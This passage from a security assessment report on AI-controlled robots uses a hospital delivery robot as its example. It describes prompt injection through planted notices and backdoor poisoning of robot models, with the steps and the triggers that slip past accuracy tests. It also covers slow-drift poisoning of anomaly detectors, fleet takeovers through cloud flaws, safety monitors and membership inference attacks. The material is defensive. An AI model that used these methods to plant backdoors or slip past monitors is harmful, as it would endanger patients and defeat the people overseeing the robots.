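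**Confirmation by a person** works best for rare actions that can wait, such as unlocking the drawer away from a ward. A person can't approve each movement of a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second. If the robot makes 100 deliveries a day with eight steps each, staff would have to approve 800 steps a day and would soon stop reading the requests. Each request should also show the actual command and destination, because a model that has followed a planted notice may describe its plan in the notice's words.

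**Narrow permissions** limit what a successful attack can do. The planner doesn't need the ability to switch off obstacle detection, raise the speed limit or send the robot to a staircase, so the maker should remove it. This works even when the model follows the planted text completely, which makes it the most dependable of the five measures. But the Go2's ordinary functions, used in combination, were enough for every harmful action that Robey and colleagues requested. A robot that may only drive and stop can still block an emergency exit. A command that is safe in an empty corridor can also become dangerous when someone steps in front of the robot, so the robot still needs a physical limit.

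Warnings need a separate rule because a robot that ignores all signs may drive across a wet floor, but *AuthGuard-R* notes that attackers can keep a robot idle with plausible false warnings. In the kitchen simulation, when the robot was given a false report that the fridge was leaking, it achieved neither its own task nor the attacker's goal in nine of ten runs. A reasonable compromise is to let text in the scene make the robot slow down, stop or call for help, but never let it permit something the robot would otherwise not do. Under this rule, the visitor with a notice can use it to delay the insulin but not to send the robot to the stairs.

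## Checking models, updates and remote access

An attacker can compromise the delivery robot's models or software before they reach the hospital, without using a sign or laser or visiting the site. The attacker can tamper with the data used to train a model, or attack through the maker's cloud service, which can update and command every robot the maker has sold.

### How a few altered examples plant a backdoor

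Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend, such as a backdoor. Robot arms often learn from demonstrations, which pair camera pictures and an instruction with the movements that a person guided the arm through. *AttackVLA* describes how an attacker can use them to tie a trigger to a movement:

1. The attacker selects a small share of the demonstrations, 4% in the main tests.
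2. In these, the attacker places an object in view, such as a blue cube, and adds a chosen word to the instruction.
3. The attacker replaces the recorded movements with different ones.
4. The developer, unaware of this, trains the model on the whole collection.

Training reduces the average error over all the examples. If *α* is the poisoned share, that average is

(1 − *α*) × (error on clean examples) + *α* × (error on poisoned examples).

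The two parts hardly conflict, because the cube and the word appear together only in the poisoned examples. The model can do well on both parts by treating the combination as a trigger and behaving normally when it is absent.

The researchers tried this on a real robot arm, where the attacker's goals were to put a piece of fried chicken in a bin or on a plate. When the trigger was present, the arm carried out the attacker's whole sequence in 50% of trials. Without the trigger, it completed 60% of its normal tasks. A tester would need to know how well a clean copy of the model does those tasks to tell whether 60% is suspicious.

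Poisoned data can be dangerous even when it makes up a small percentage of a large collection. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could create a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

An accuracy test uses typical inputs, which rarely contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one of every 10,000 corridor scenes. A test with 1,000 scenes has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including it at least once, and one failure would look like an ordinary mistake.

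In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a driving system's world model, which predicts the next few frames of video so that another model can plan a path. In 5% of the training clips, they added an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the first four frames but not the next four, so the model learned that such riders disappear. When the rider was in all four opening frames, the poisoned system erased the rider from its prediction and planned to drive on in 86.2% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a clean system.

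On clips without the rider, the poisoned system's planned paths were slightly closer to the correct ones than the clean system's, so someone choosing between the two on accuracy would have picked the poisoned one. Inspecting the planner's training data would not have revealed the poisoning, because nobody had altered that data. The study used recorded video and measured planned paths, not collisions.

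A trigger can be invisible. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger was the past actions of a robot controlled by a language model. The attack began only after 20 steps, so a test that stopped after 15 would not have set it off. The attack succeeded in nearly every trial, while robots without the trigger often completed eight to ten of their ten tasks.

The resulting movement can itself be dangerous. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect backdoors while a robot is running, includes a demonstration with a real arm that was supposed to put a carrot in a pot. When an aubergine was in view, the arm picked up a knife instead and moved it towards the middle of the workspace.

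### Detectors that learn from the plant they protect

Some industrial plants use anomaly detectors that learn the normal pattern of sensor readings. Operators retrain these detectors on recent data because pumps wear out and seasons change. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) treats this kind of loop, in which operating data returns to the training environment, as a normal part of an AI system. An attacker who controls a sensor therefore also supplies some of the training data.

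In 2021, Moshe Kravchik, Battista Biggio and Asaf Shabtai showed that false readings during retraining could make neural-network detectors miss later attacks. They used synthetic data and data from a real industrial control system.

The attacker can change the readings slowly. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a pressure reading is more than 5% from normal, and each week the plant resets normal to that week's average. If the attacker raises the false reading by 4% a week, no alarm sounds. After ten weeks, "normal" is about 1.48 times its original value (1.04¹⁰), and the detector would accept a real pressure 48% too high.

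Keeping older data in the training set slows this drift. A better safeguard is to test every retrained detector on a fixed set of recorded attacks and to keep a pressure limit that retraining cannot change. Neither will catch a small drift that stays within that limit and looks like normal wear.

### From one Jeep to whole fleets

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee while the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a motorway in St Louis. Greenberg had agreed to the test. The researchers reached the car's entertainment system over the mobile phone network and cut the transmission, which left Greenberg crawling in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the car slid into a ditch. They could also track a Jeep's location and speed. A chip that linked the entertainment system to the rest of the car had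 accepted their altered software because it did not check for a signature. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published in September 2025. It affected the Bluetooth set-up of two four-legged and two humanoid models from the Chinese maker Unitree. All four used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone with them could take full control of any affected robot within range. The researchers warned that an infected robot could infect others on its own. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

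A flaw in a cloud service, like a shared key, can expose a fleet. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme took over Unitree's G1 humanoid after about three months of work. Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme spread the attack from one robot to another, but tested this on only two robots. He warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 41 kg. Unitree fixed the cloud flaw before he published. According to the conference programme of CCC, the German hackers' association, another team had found a cloud flaw that exposed every G1 connected to the internet.

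It is less clear what a G1 sends to outside servers when nobody has hacked it. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded one robot's traffic for ten minutes. Every 300 seconds, it sent about 4.6 kilobytes of data on its battery, joints, orientation and software, without notifying the user. The researchers call the robot a surveillance "trojan horse", but they did not confirm that it sent sound or video. They also report a data rate of about 1.03 megabits per second on the main connection, but the recorded messages account for only about 0.0001 megabits per second. Either the reported rate describes something else or the robot was sending data that the researchers did not identify.

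Robot vacuums have exposed far more homes. Sammy Azdoufal, who later found the flaws in the Eiliko companion robots, wanted to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. He extracted the security token for his own vacuum, and DJI's servers accepted it for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that Azdoufal chose not to exploit the access and that DJI says it has fixed the problem.

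The Shark vacuums described earlier each had their own certificate, but each certificate's permissions also covered other customers' machines. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that the researcher observed more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one cloud region in 24 hours, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a command probe. The researcher took control only of vacuums he had bought. According to James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he reported the flaw in March and SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July.

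In May 2024, real attackers also hijacked Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities, driving them around and shouting insults through their speakers. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused on other sites.

| Device | Who did it | What moved | Images or other data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Attackers | Vacuums drove around homes | Live camera view |
| Four Unitree models, 2025 | Researchers | The published test only rebooted a robot | None reported |
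| Unitree G1, 2026 | Researcher | No movement reported, but full control was possible | Sound and video were within reach |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | An owner, by accident | His own vacuum, with control of others possible | Live video, sound and home maps |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | Researcher | A second vacuum he owned came under his control | On some models, live video, home map and Wi-Fi password |
| Vision 60 robot dog, 2026 | Researchers | No movement reported, but steering was possible | Live camera view |
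| Eiliko robots, 2026 | Researcher | Nothing, but he changed what one robot said | Conversations, and children's photos at public web addresses |

An older case may also involve attackers. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports on a hidden remote-access route in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, not a backdoor in a trained model. Unitree said "hackers" had obtained a management key and used it to change data and programs on users' machines, but it may have meant the researchers who exposed the route.

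### Five checks, in order

**Origin and signature of model files and data.** The assessor should ask the maker where each model and dataset came from, and confirm that the files match the publisher's digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the file. A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a developer may unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and then sign it. The assessor should also open unfamiliar files on an isolated computer first, because a model file can contain ordinary malware. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others were still appearing a year later.

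**Behaviour tests with suspected triggers.** Testers should have the robot repeat the same job with and without a range of objects, colours, words and starting positions. Each run should last longer than a normal delivery. An inexact guess at the trigger can sometimes reveal a backdoor. The trigger in Shuai and colleagues' poisoned system was the rider with the yellow helmet, but the system also ignored the danger in 31.4% of cases with a yellow bicycle and 24.6% with a rider in blue. Smith and Ingram describe backdoors that become active only when someone compresses a model to fit a smaller computer, so the test must use the version of the model that runs on the robot.

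Passing this check shows only that the triggers the assessor tried did not work. Just 100 objects and 100 words make 10,000 pairs to try. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes driving models trained to misbehave only when nearby vehicles move in an exact pattern. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) studies backdoors that a second signal can suppress.

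Filtering the inputs does not replace these tests. In *AttackVLA*'s simulations with one model, the backdoor still worked about 75% of the time when noise was added to the pictures, and 55% of the time when a language model screened the instructions. A protective instruction stopped the attack completely but also made the robot fail all its normal tasks.

**Signed updates.** The assessor should try to install two updates on a test robot, first one with a single altered byte and then a genuine but outdated version. The robot should refuse both. The second test matters because an old version can have a valid signature and a known flaw. The attackers in Lviv installed older firmware on the heating controllers to remove their monitoring. Neither test detects an intruder inside the maker's systems. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in a signed update from the software company SolarWinds, and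 about 18,000 customers installed it.

Updates also help only if the maker writes them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on a new public database in which 127 of 255 robot flaws, or 49.8%, had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software.

**Separate credentials for each device.** The Shark case shows that having a different certificate in each robot is not enough. The assessor should use one robot's credentials to request a second robot's video, map and movement controls. The server should refuse every request. This test would have exposed the Shark flaw, but it can't detect a stolen staff password, an administrator's account that controls every robot, or flaws in shared software. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code.

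**Operation without the cloud.** The assessor should disconnect the robot from the internet during a delivery and check that it finishes the job or stops somewhere safe. A robot that passes can stay on an isolated network, out of reach of an intruder in the maker's cloud. But isolation doesn't stop a backdoor in the robot's model or a Bluetooth attack from the corridor. An isolated robot also misses security fixes unless staff install them by hand.

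Storing some data on a device protects privacy less than disconnecting the device does. The Romo stored its room maps locally, but as DroneXL (2026) points out, this did not protect its live camera feed.

### Why fleet size matters

Suppose an attacker needs 500 hours to find a flaw in the delivery robot's cloud service, and then one second of computer time to send a harmful command to each robot. Attacking 5,000 robots would take less than an hour and a half longer than attacking one, an increase of about 0.3%.

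The expected harm grows much faster. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year and each commanded robot has a 2% chance of injuring someone, the expected number of injuries per year is

0.01 × *N* × 0.02,

where *N* is the number of robots. For one robot this is 0.0002, or one injury in 5,000 years. For 5,000 robots it is one injury a year. The real difference is probably larger, because a bigger fleet is also a more attractive target and the 1% would rise with it.

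An average of one injury a year is misleading, however. Unrelated faults in 5,000 robots would spread the injuries over time and place, but a shared flaw would cause none in most years and then could hurt about 100 people on the same morning. All the robots might also stop delivering medicines, including in hospitals where nobody was hurt. A record with no injuries therefore provides little evidence about this risk.

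The calculation applies to flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet. A Bluetooth attack requires someone to get near each robot, so the effort grows with the number of sites unless the infection spreads by itself. Even then, it can reach only robots that come within range of one another.

A hospital with four robots can expect 0.0008 injuries a year, so it has little reason to pay for a deep investigation of the cloud service. The maker is responsible for all 5,000 robots, so the hospital should ask for the maker's own test results, how many robots a single account can command, and whether updates go out in stages. If the maker updates 50 robots and waits a day before updating the rest, a harmful update that acts at once affects 1% of the fleet, but one that acts after a week would still reach every robot.

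## Limiting what a compromised system can physically do

The tests so far can miss a backdoor, a well-worded sign or a flaw in the maker's cloud service. The assessor should therefore also assume that an attacker already controls the delivery robot's models or its network. The assessor then needs to work out which commands could hurt someone, and what outside the models would stop those commands.

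### Listing the dangerous commands

STPA-Sec is a method for finding these commands. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, developed it by extending System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that engineers use to prevent accidents, to cover deliberate attacks. It begins with the losses to prevent, not with a list of possible attackers:

1. Name the losses, such as an injured patient or stolen medicine.
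2. Draw the control structure, showing what sends commands to what and which readings come back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be dangerous.
4. Work out what could cause each dangerous command, including an attacker.
5. Turn the results into limits that the machine must always obey.

The third step uses a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder to overlook a case. The table applies them to four of the robot's commands.

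| Command | Given when it shouldn't be | Not given when needed | Given too early or too late | Lasts too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Towards a person or a staircase | Robot stays in front of a fire exit | Moves off while someone is loading it | Carries on past the ward door |
| Brake | Stops dead in a lift doorway | Doesn't slow for a person | Brakes half a second late | Lets go on a ramp |
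| Unlock the drawer | In a public corridor | Nurse can't reach the insulin | Before the robot gets to the ward | Stays open after the nurse leaves |
| Lower the speed limit | In an empty corridor, delaying blood samples | Robot enters a crowded ward at full speed | After it has already entered | Ends before the ward is clear |

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot used in breast screening, also covers commands with the wrong content. For the delivery robot, that might be a "drive" command sent at the right time but with the wrong destination.

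STPA-Sec differs from the accident version mainly in the fourth step. If the robot doesn't slow for a person, an accident analysis would include causes such as a dirty camera or worn brakes. STPA-Sec adds a printed pattern, a false distance reading and altered software. All five causes lead to the same speed limit, under which the robot must always be able to stop in the space ahead. A limit like this also protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet, if they work by making the robot drive too fast.

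The method can't prove that the list is complete, because it depends on people who know the hospital, and an attacker may combine commands that are harmless separately, such as stopping one robot at each end of a corridor. Learned models make the fourth step harder. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks. Engineers can't read a network's weights to find out when it would fail to brake. They can still list the commands that reach the motors, so those commands are the best place to put the limits.

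### Searching a control program automatically

Software can do part of the fourth step. *Rampo* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2024) describes a tool that looks for ways a control program could push a machine past a safety limit. The tool works on the compiled program, so an assessor doesn't need the maker's source code, but the tool does require a model of how the machine moves.

A control program contains branches, such as "if the speed is above 80, do this, otherwise do that". Each route through the branches is a path, and the program may take a different one every time it runs. With three paths and ten runs in a row, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, too many to examine one by one in a larger program. Rampo reduces the work in four steps:

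1. It extracts the paths and the sensor values that lead to each.
2. It calculates the highest and lowest command that each path can produce.
3. It searches a simulation for a series of commands within those ranges that breaks the safety limit.
4. It checks whether the real program could produce that series, then narrows the ranges and searches again.

If no series within a range breaks the limit, the tool can discard every sequence in that range at once. In a test with a simulated drone that had to stay below a set height, Rampo found 14 dangerous sequences in 191 seconds. An existing search tool found nine of them in 147 seconds. Rampo was 3 to 98 times faster than an exhaustive search at finding the same number of dangerous sequences.

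Another test used a simulated car engine whose program reads the car's speed and the engine's revolutions per minute. Rampo found one dangerous sequence when the readings were unaltered. When an attacker could change them by up to 2%, altering either reading alone produced no new dangerous sequence, but altering both produced a second. A change this small can matter near a threshold in the program, because a true speed of 79 can read as 80.5 and trigger the branch for speeds above 80. An assessor who alters one sensor at a time could miss an attack that requires changes to both readings.

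Tsujio and colleagues describe the tool as sound but not complete. The sequences it reports break the limit in the simulation, but it may miss others because part of the search is random. The test programs were only a few lines long. For the delivery robot, the method is much better suited to the small program that limits the speed than to the language model that plans the route.

### Limits that the planner can't change

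*Cyber Vulnerabilities in ICS* (Khan, 2019) lists three ways to enforce a limit: design, procedures, and social controls such as regulation and insurance. A collision happens too quickly for staff to follow a procedure, so the limits that prevent collisions have to be part of the design.

A hardwired stop cuts power to the motors through a circuit that contains no software. The robot could have emergency buttons on each side and a pressure-sensitive bumper. Its brakes should need power to stay released, so that a cut wire stops the robot instead of disabling the brakes. An intruder in the cloud can't override this circuit, but a button works only if someone reaches it, and a bumper only after contact.

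An interlock prevents one action while another condition holds. For example, a switch on the drawer can keep the motors off while the drawer is open, so a false command can't move the robot while a nurse is loading it. Interlocks cover only the combinations the engineers thought of, which is a good reason to draw up the table of commands first.

A rate limit restricts how quickly something can change. If the robot can gain no more than 0.25 m/s of speed each second, it needs six seconds to reach full speed from a standstill. One second after a false command, it has reached only 0.25 m/s and has about 3 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 112.5 joules at full speed. This gives people near a parked robot time to step away but doesn't help someone in the path of a robot that is already moving fast.

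A separate safety controller can enforce limits that depend on the situation, such as a lower speed near people. It should have its own processor and a direct connection to the brakes. If a program on the planner's computer enforces the limit, an intruder who takes over that computer can switch the program off.

### How fast the robot may go

Suppose it takes 0.5 seconds from the moment a person comes into view until the brakes act, and the robot then slows by 1 m/s every second. At a speed *v*, with a delay *t* and braking *a*, the stopping distance is

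*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*).

At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.75 metres during the delay and 1.125 metres while braking, a total of 1.875 metres. If a person is only 1 metre away, the robot can't stop in time. Solving the formula for the speed gives

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *a* × *t*.

For *d* = 1, this is √2.25 − 0.5 = 1 m/s. The safety controller must therefore slow the robot to 1 m/s by the time it is 1 metre from a person, and to about 0.62 m/s by the time it is at half a metre.

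These limits are reliable only if the values used to calculate them are accurate. If a wet floor halves the braking to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance from full speed rises to 3 metres. The formula also assumes the person is standing still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers another 2.8 metres in the two seconds it needs to stop on a dry floor. The engineers should use the slowest reaction and the weakest braking they expect, and store these values where neither the planner nor an ordinary update can change them.

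### Letting a simple controller take over

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to a whole controller. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine in normal conditions. A monitor constantly checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe, and hands control to the backup just before that stops being possible. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early form, the Simplex architecture. US F-16 fighters have a related system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

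For the delivery robot, the language-model planner is the complex controller, and the backup only brakes in a straight line. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 0.15 metres between checks at full speed. The monitor must therefore hand control to the backup when an obstacle is 1.875 + 0.15 = 2.025 metres away, even if the planner's command is to keep going.

Engineers only have to verify the monitor, the backup and the brakes, which is far easier than verifying a language model. If these work, a planner that is wrong, poisoned or controlled by an attacker can't make the robot hit a stationary obstacle. But the backup's action must itself be safe, and that depends on the machine, since a robot in a corridor can brake but a drone that cuts its motors falls. The guarantee also fails if the monitor receives a false distance to the obstacle.

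### Why the limiter needs its own sensor

Suppose the speed limiter uses the same distance readings as the planner, and an attacker makes a person 1 metre away appear to be 2 metres away. The formula allows about 1.56 m/s at 2 metres, which is more than the robot's top speed. The limiter therefore lets the robot continue at 1.5 m/s, although the safe speed is 1 m/s.

Even if the robot detects the mistake at that moment and orders a full stop, it travels 0.75 metres before the brakes act. Only 0.25 metres remain for braking, so the robot hits the person at √(1.5² − 2 × 1 × 0.25), or about 1.3 m/s. It still has 78% of its original kinetic energy, even though the limiter's program and brakes worked as designed.

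The limiter therefore needs its own sensor, wired directly to the safety controller, so that an intruder in the robot's main computer can't alter its readings. A different type of sensor is better than a second copy, because a laser or printed pattern that fools one type is less likely to fool the other. When the two sensors measure different distances, the limiter should use the shorter one. Someone could still attack both sensors from the corridor, but that takes more equipment and preparation.

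A fixed speed limit protects people even if every distance sensor fails, since enforcing it requires only a measurement of wheel speed. At 0.5 m/s the robot stops within 0.375 metres and has 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, a ninth of the amount at full speed, but a 60-metre trip takes two minutes instead of 40 seconds. A hospital could accept slower trips on crowded wards and allow higher speeds in service corridors, as long as the planner doesn't determine which area the robot is in.

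To test the limits, the assessor should replace the planner with a program that always requests the most dangerous command in the table. The program might tell the robot to drive at full speed towards a dummy, move with the drawer open or raise its speed limit. This is better than waiting for a sign to fool the planner, because it shows what the robot would do after any successful attack on the model. The assessor should repeat the runs with false readings on the main sensors, a full load and a wet floor.

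### Protecting the safety controller from the network

Attackers can target the safety controller itself, as they did in the Triton attack. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in August 2026 that attackers who reach industrial controllers could cause injuries by manipulating interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. The robot's safety controller should have no wireless connection, and changing its program should require a cable and a physical key. Staff should remove the key after maintenance, because a key left in the switch gives little protection.

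For equipment that does need a network, the five agencies recommend a buffer zone between office and industrial networks, a second proof of identity for all remote access and, where practical, gateways that let data out but not in. They also point out that owners may not realise their equipment is exposed when a contractor has remote access. The assessor should therefore check the actual connections instead of relying on the network diagram.

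CISA and its partner agencies gave similar advice for AI in December 2025. They recommend "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends selected data out to the model and the model has no permanent route back in. This works well for a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance, but not for the delivery robot's planner, which has to send commands to the wheels. The agencies also advise limiting active control by AI without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person can't approve each of the robot's movements, so the safety controller has to do most of the limiting.

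Separation can fail, so staff also need a way to detect changes. The August advisory recommends comparing controllers' firmware with a trusted copy and watching for commands that change a controller outside maintenance hours or without a work order. An assessor can test this by making a harmless, authorised change without telling the staff who monitor the system, and timing how long they take to find it.

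An AI monitor should not be the only source of alarms. CORDIS's *Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2025 demonstration in which KINAITICS, an EU research project, poisoned a model that looked for defects in a structure. A physical trigger then made the model suppress its alarms. The model detected the defects again after retraining, but somebody must first notice that the alarms have stopped. A separate alarm with a fixed threshold would not have the same weakness.

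### False stops, manual work and recovery drills

Every limit will sometimes stop the robot when there is no danger. If the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, stops needlessly on 2% of them, and each stop takes a member of staff five minutes to clear, the hospital loses ten minutes of staff time a day, or about 61 hours a year. If there is one real danger a year, staff will deal with 730 false stops for each real one. They may start to restart the robot without looking, or ask the maker to loosen the limit.

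The December guidance recommends this comparison between false alarms and real ones, and warns that false alarms cause downtime and distract operators, which can lead to further mistakes. Slowing the robot before stopping it avoids some of these problems. Staff should be able to restart the robot only while standing next to it, and should record the cause of each stop. If one glass door causes half the stops, covering the glass is better than weakening the limit everywhere.

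Stopping isn't always safe. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit has to be movable by hand, so it needs a mechanical brake release that works without its software.

The agencies recommend a way to return to conventional automation or manual work, with set thresholds for when to do so. They also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it. A written plan may therefore be useless by the time the hospital needs it. A drill for the delivery robot could go like this:

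1. Someone announces, without warning, that the robots can't be trusted.
2. Staff stop all the robots and disconnect them from the network.
3. Porters deliver the urgent medicines by hand.
4. Technicians find and close the attacker's route before restoring anything.
5. They reinstall the software from a trusted offline copy and check every safety limit.
6. One robot runs under supervision before the others return to work.

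The fourth step is easy to skip under pressure. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant loaded backups while the attackers were still in the network. The drill should record both how long the first urgent medicine takes to arrive and how long the robots are out of service. A hospital that restores its robots in an hour but delivers insulin 50 minutes late has a serious gap in its plan. The drill should also include a night shift, when fewer porters are available.

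### What EU law requires

Three European laws cover much of this, and their dates changed recently or have yet to arrive.

| Law | Dates | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure design, security updates and reports of exploited flaws |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with new AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | Machines that stay safe, including when someone tampers with their controls |
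| AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to design them securely, fix flaws during a stated support period and send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw. The reporting duty has applied since September, so a hospital can already ask the robot's maker how it complies. The design requirements don't apply yet.

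The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, the corrected date given in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. According to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, connections to other equipment, including remote ones, must not create a hazardous situation. A machine whose behaviour can change after its sale must stay within the limits that its maker assessed. The speed and distance limits described above are one way to meet both requirements.

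The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) counts software as a possible safety component. It excludes cars, machinery specially designed for the military or police, and many household appliances, so an assessor can't assume that it covers a robot vacuum or a police robot. A hospital that changes its robots' software should check whether the change is a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures of certain kinds. Whoever makes such a change may have to take on the manufacturer's duties.

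Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the attacks in this report. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change their use, outputs or performance, including through poisoned data, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to make these systems robust. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

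Under the same amendment, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that makers had faced overlapping duties under two laws. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The robot's maker can't yet know the exact wording of these requirements, so Article 15 is the best available guide to their content.

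These requirements will apply only to high-risk AI, and whether a component is high-risk depends partly on whether it is a safety component. A component can meet that definition either by performing a safety function or because its failure endangers people's health and safety. The second criterion plausibly covers a planner that can send 100 kg towards a staircase, unless independent limits prevent it. It could apply even if the maker argued that the planner only automates deliveries, since the amendment's introduction says that automation alone is not a safety function. The model that ranks deliveries by urgency needs a separate legal check, because AI for emergency patient triage is a listed high-risk use.

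High-risk AI that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. This doesn't extend to accuracy or robustness. A robot with signed updates and strong passwords can still mistake an occupied corridor for an empty one, so the assessor should ask for the stopping tests as well as the declaration.

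## Testing whether a model reveals who was in its training data

A speed limit protects people in the corridor, but not the privacy of the patients whose records were used to train the delivery robot's urgency model. In a membership inference attack, someone queries the model to try to work out whether a particular patient's record was in its training data. The attack can succeed even if the model never outputs any part of a record.

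### Why membership alone can harm

The harm depends on what the people in the training data have in common. If the maker trained the urgency model on everyone the hospital admitted over ten years, a successful attack reveals only that a person was once a patient there, but if the training data came only from patients of the HIV clinic, it reveals a diagnosis. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives the similar example of a medical study, where taking part can indicate that someone has the disease.

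The attacker must already have the record, or something close to it, and uses the model only to check whether the record was in the training data. An insurer might hold a patient's age, blood results and medicines without knowing which clinic treated the patient. If the record already states the diagnosis, the attack reveals little more. An assessor should therefore write down what an attacker would learn from membership beyond what the record shows.

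### From DNA studies to machine learning

In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that even published averages can reveal who took part in a study. Genetic studies often published how common each of many DNA variants was among their participants. Homer's team compared a person's DNA with these figures and with those for the general population. Suppose 30% of the population and 31% of the participants have a certain variant. Having it makes a person very slightly more likely to have been a participant. One variant proves nothing, but the evidence adds up over many thousands of them. The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such figures from open access.

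In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning. They attacked models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial training services, using only the models' outputs. One of their datasets consisted of hospital discharge records. The attack works because training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so the model tends to be more confident about those than about new ones.

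### Three attacks, from cheap to costly

The attack that requires the least computation uses the model's loss, a measure of its error. For a classifier, the loss is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.01 when *p* is 99% and 0.69 when *p* is 50%. The attacker flags every record with a loss below a threshold as a member of the training data. This takes one query per record, but it can wrongly flag easy records, which have a low loss even if the model didn't train on them.

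In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a loss-threshold attack on an image classifier. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were in the training data. None of the 1% with the highest loss were. The attack was therefore good at identifying images the model had not trained on, which attackers rarely want to know.

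Shokri's team used shadow models, which imitate the target model. The attacker trains them on similar data and so knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker then trains a separate classifier to tell from a shadow model's output whether a record was in its training data, and applies that classifier to the target's output. This takes much more computation, and it still doesn't account for some records being easier to predict than others.

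The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, makes that allowance by judging each record separately:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Each shadow model gives a probability *p* for the record's correct answer, which the attacker converts to a score, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). These scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
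3. The attacker calculates the average and standard deviation of the scores for each half.
4. The attacker gets the target model's score and calculates how much likelier it is if the record was a member.

Suppose a patient's scores average 4 when the record is in the training data and 2 when it isn't, each with a standard deviation of 1. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 98% and 88%. The target model's score is 5, or about 99.3%, which is one standard deviation above the member average and three above the non-member average. The likelihood ratio is

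e^(−1²/2) ÷ e^(−3²/2) = e⁴ ≈ 55.

The score is about 55 times more likely for a member than for a non-member. For a second patient with an easier record, the averages might be 5.1 and 5.0. The same score of 5 would then have a ratio very close to 1 and give no evidence of membership, but a loss threshold would treat the two patients the same.

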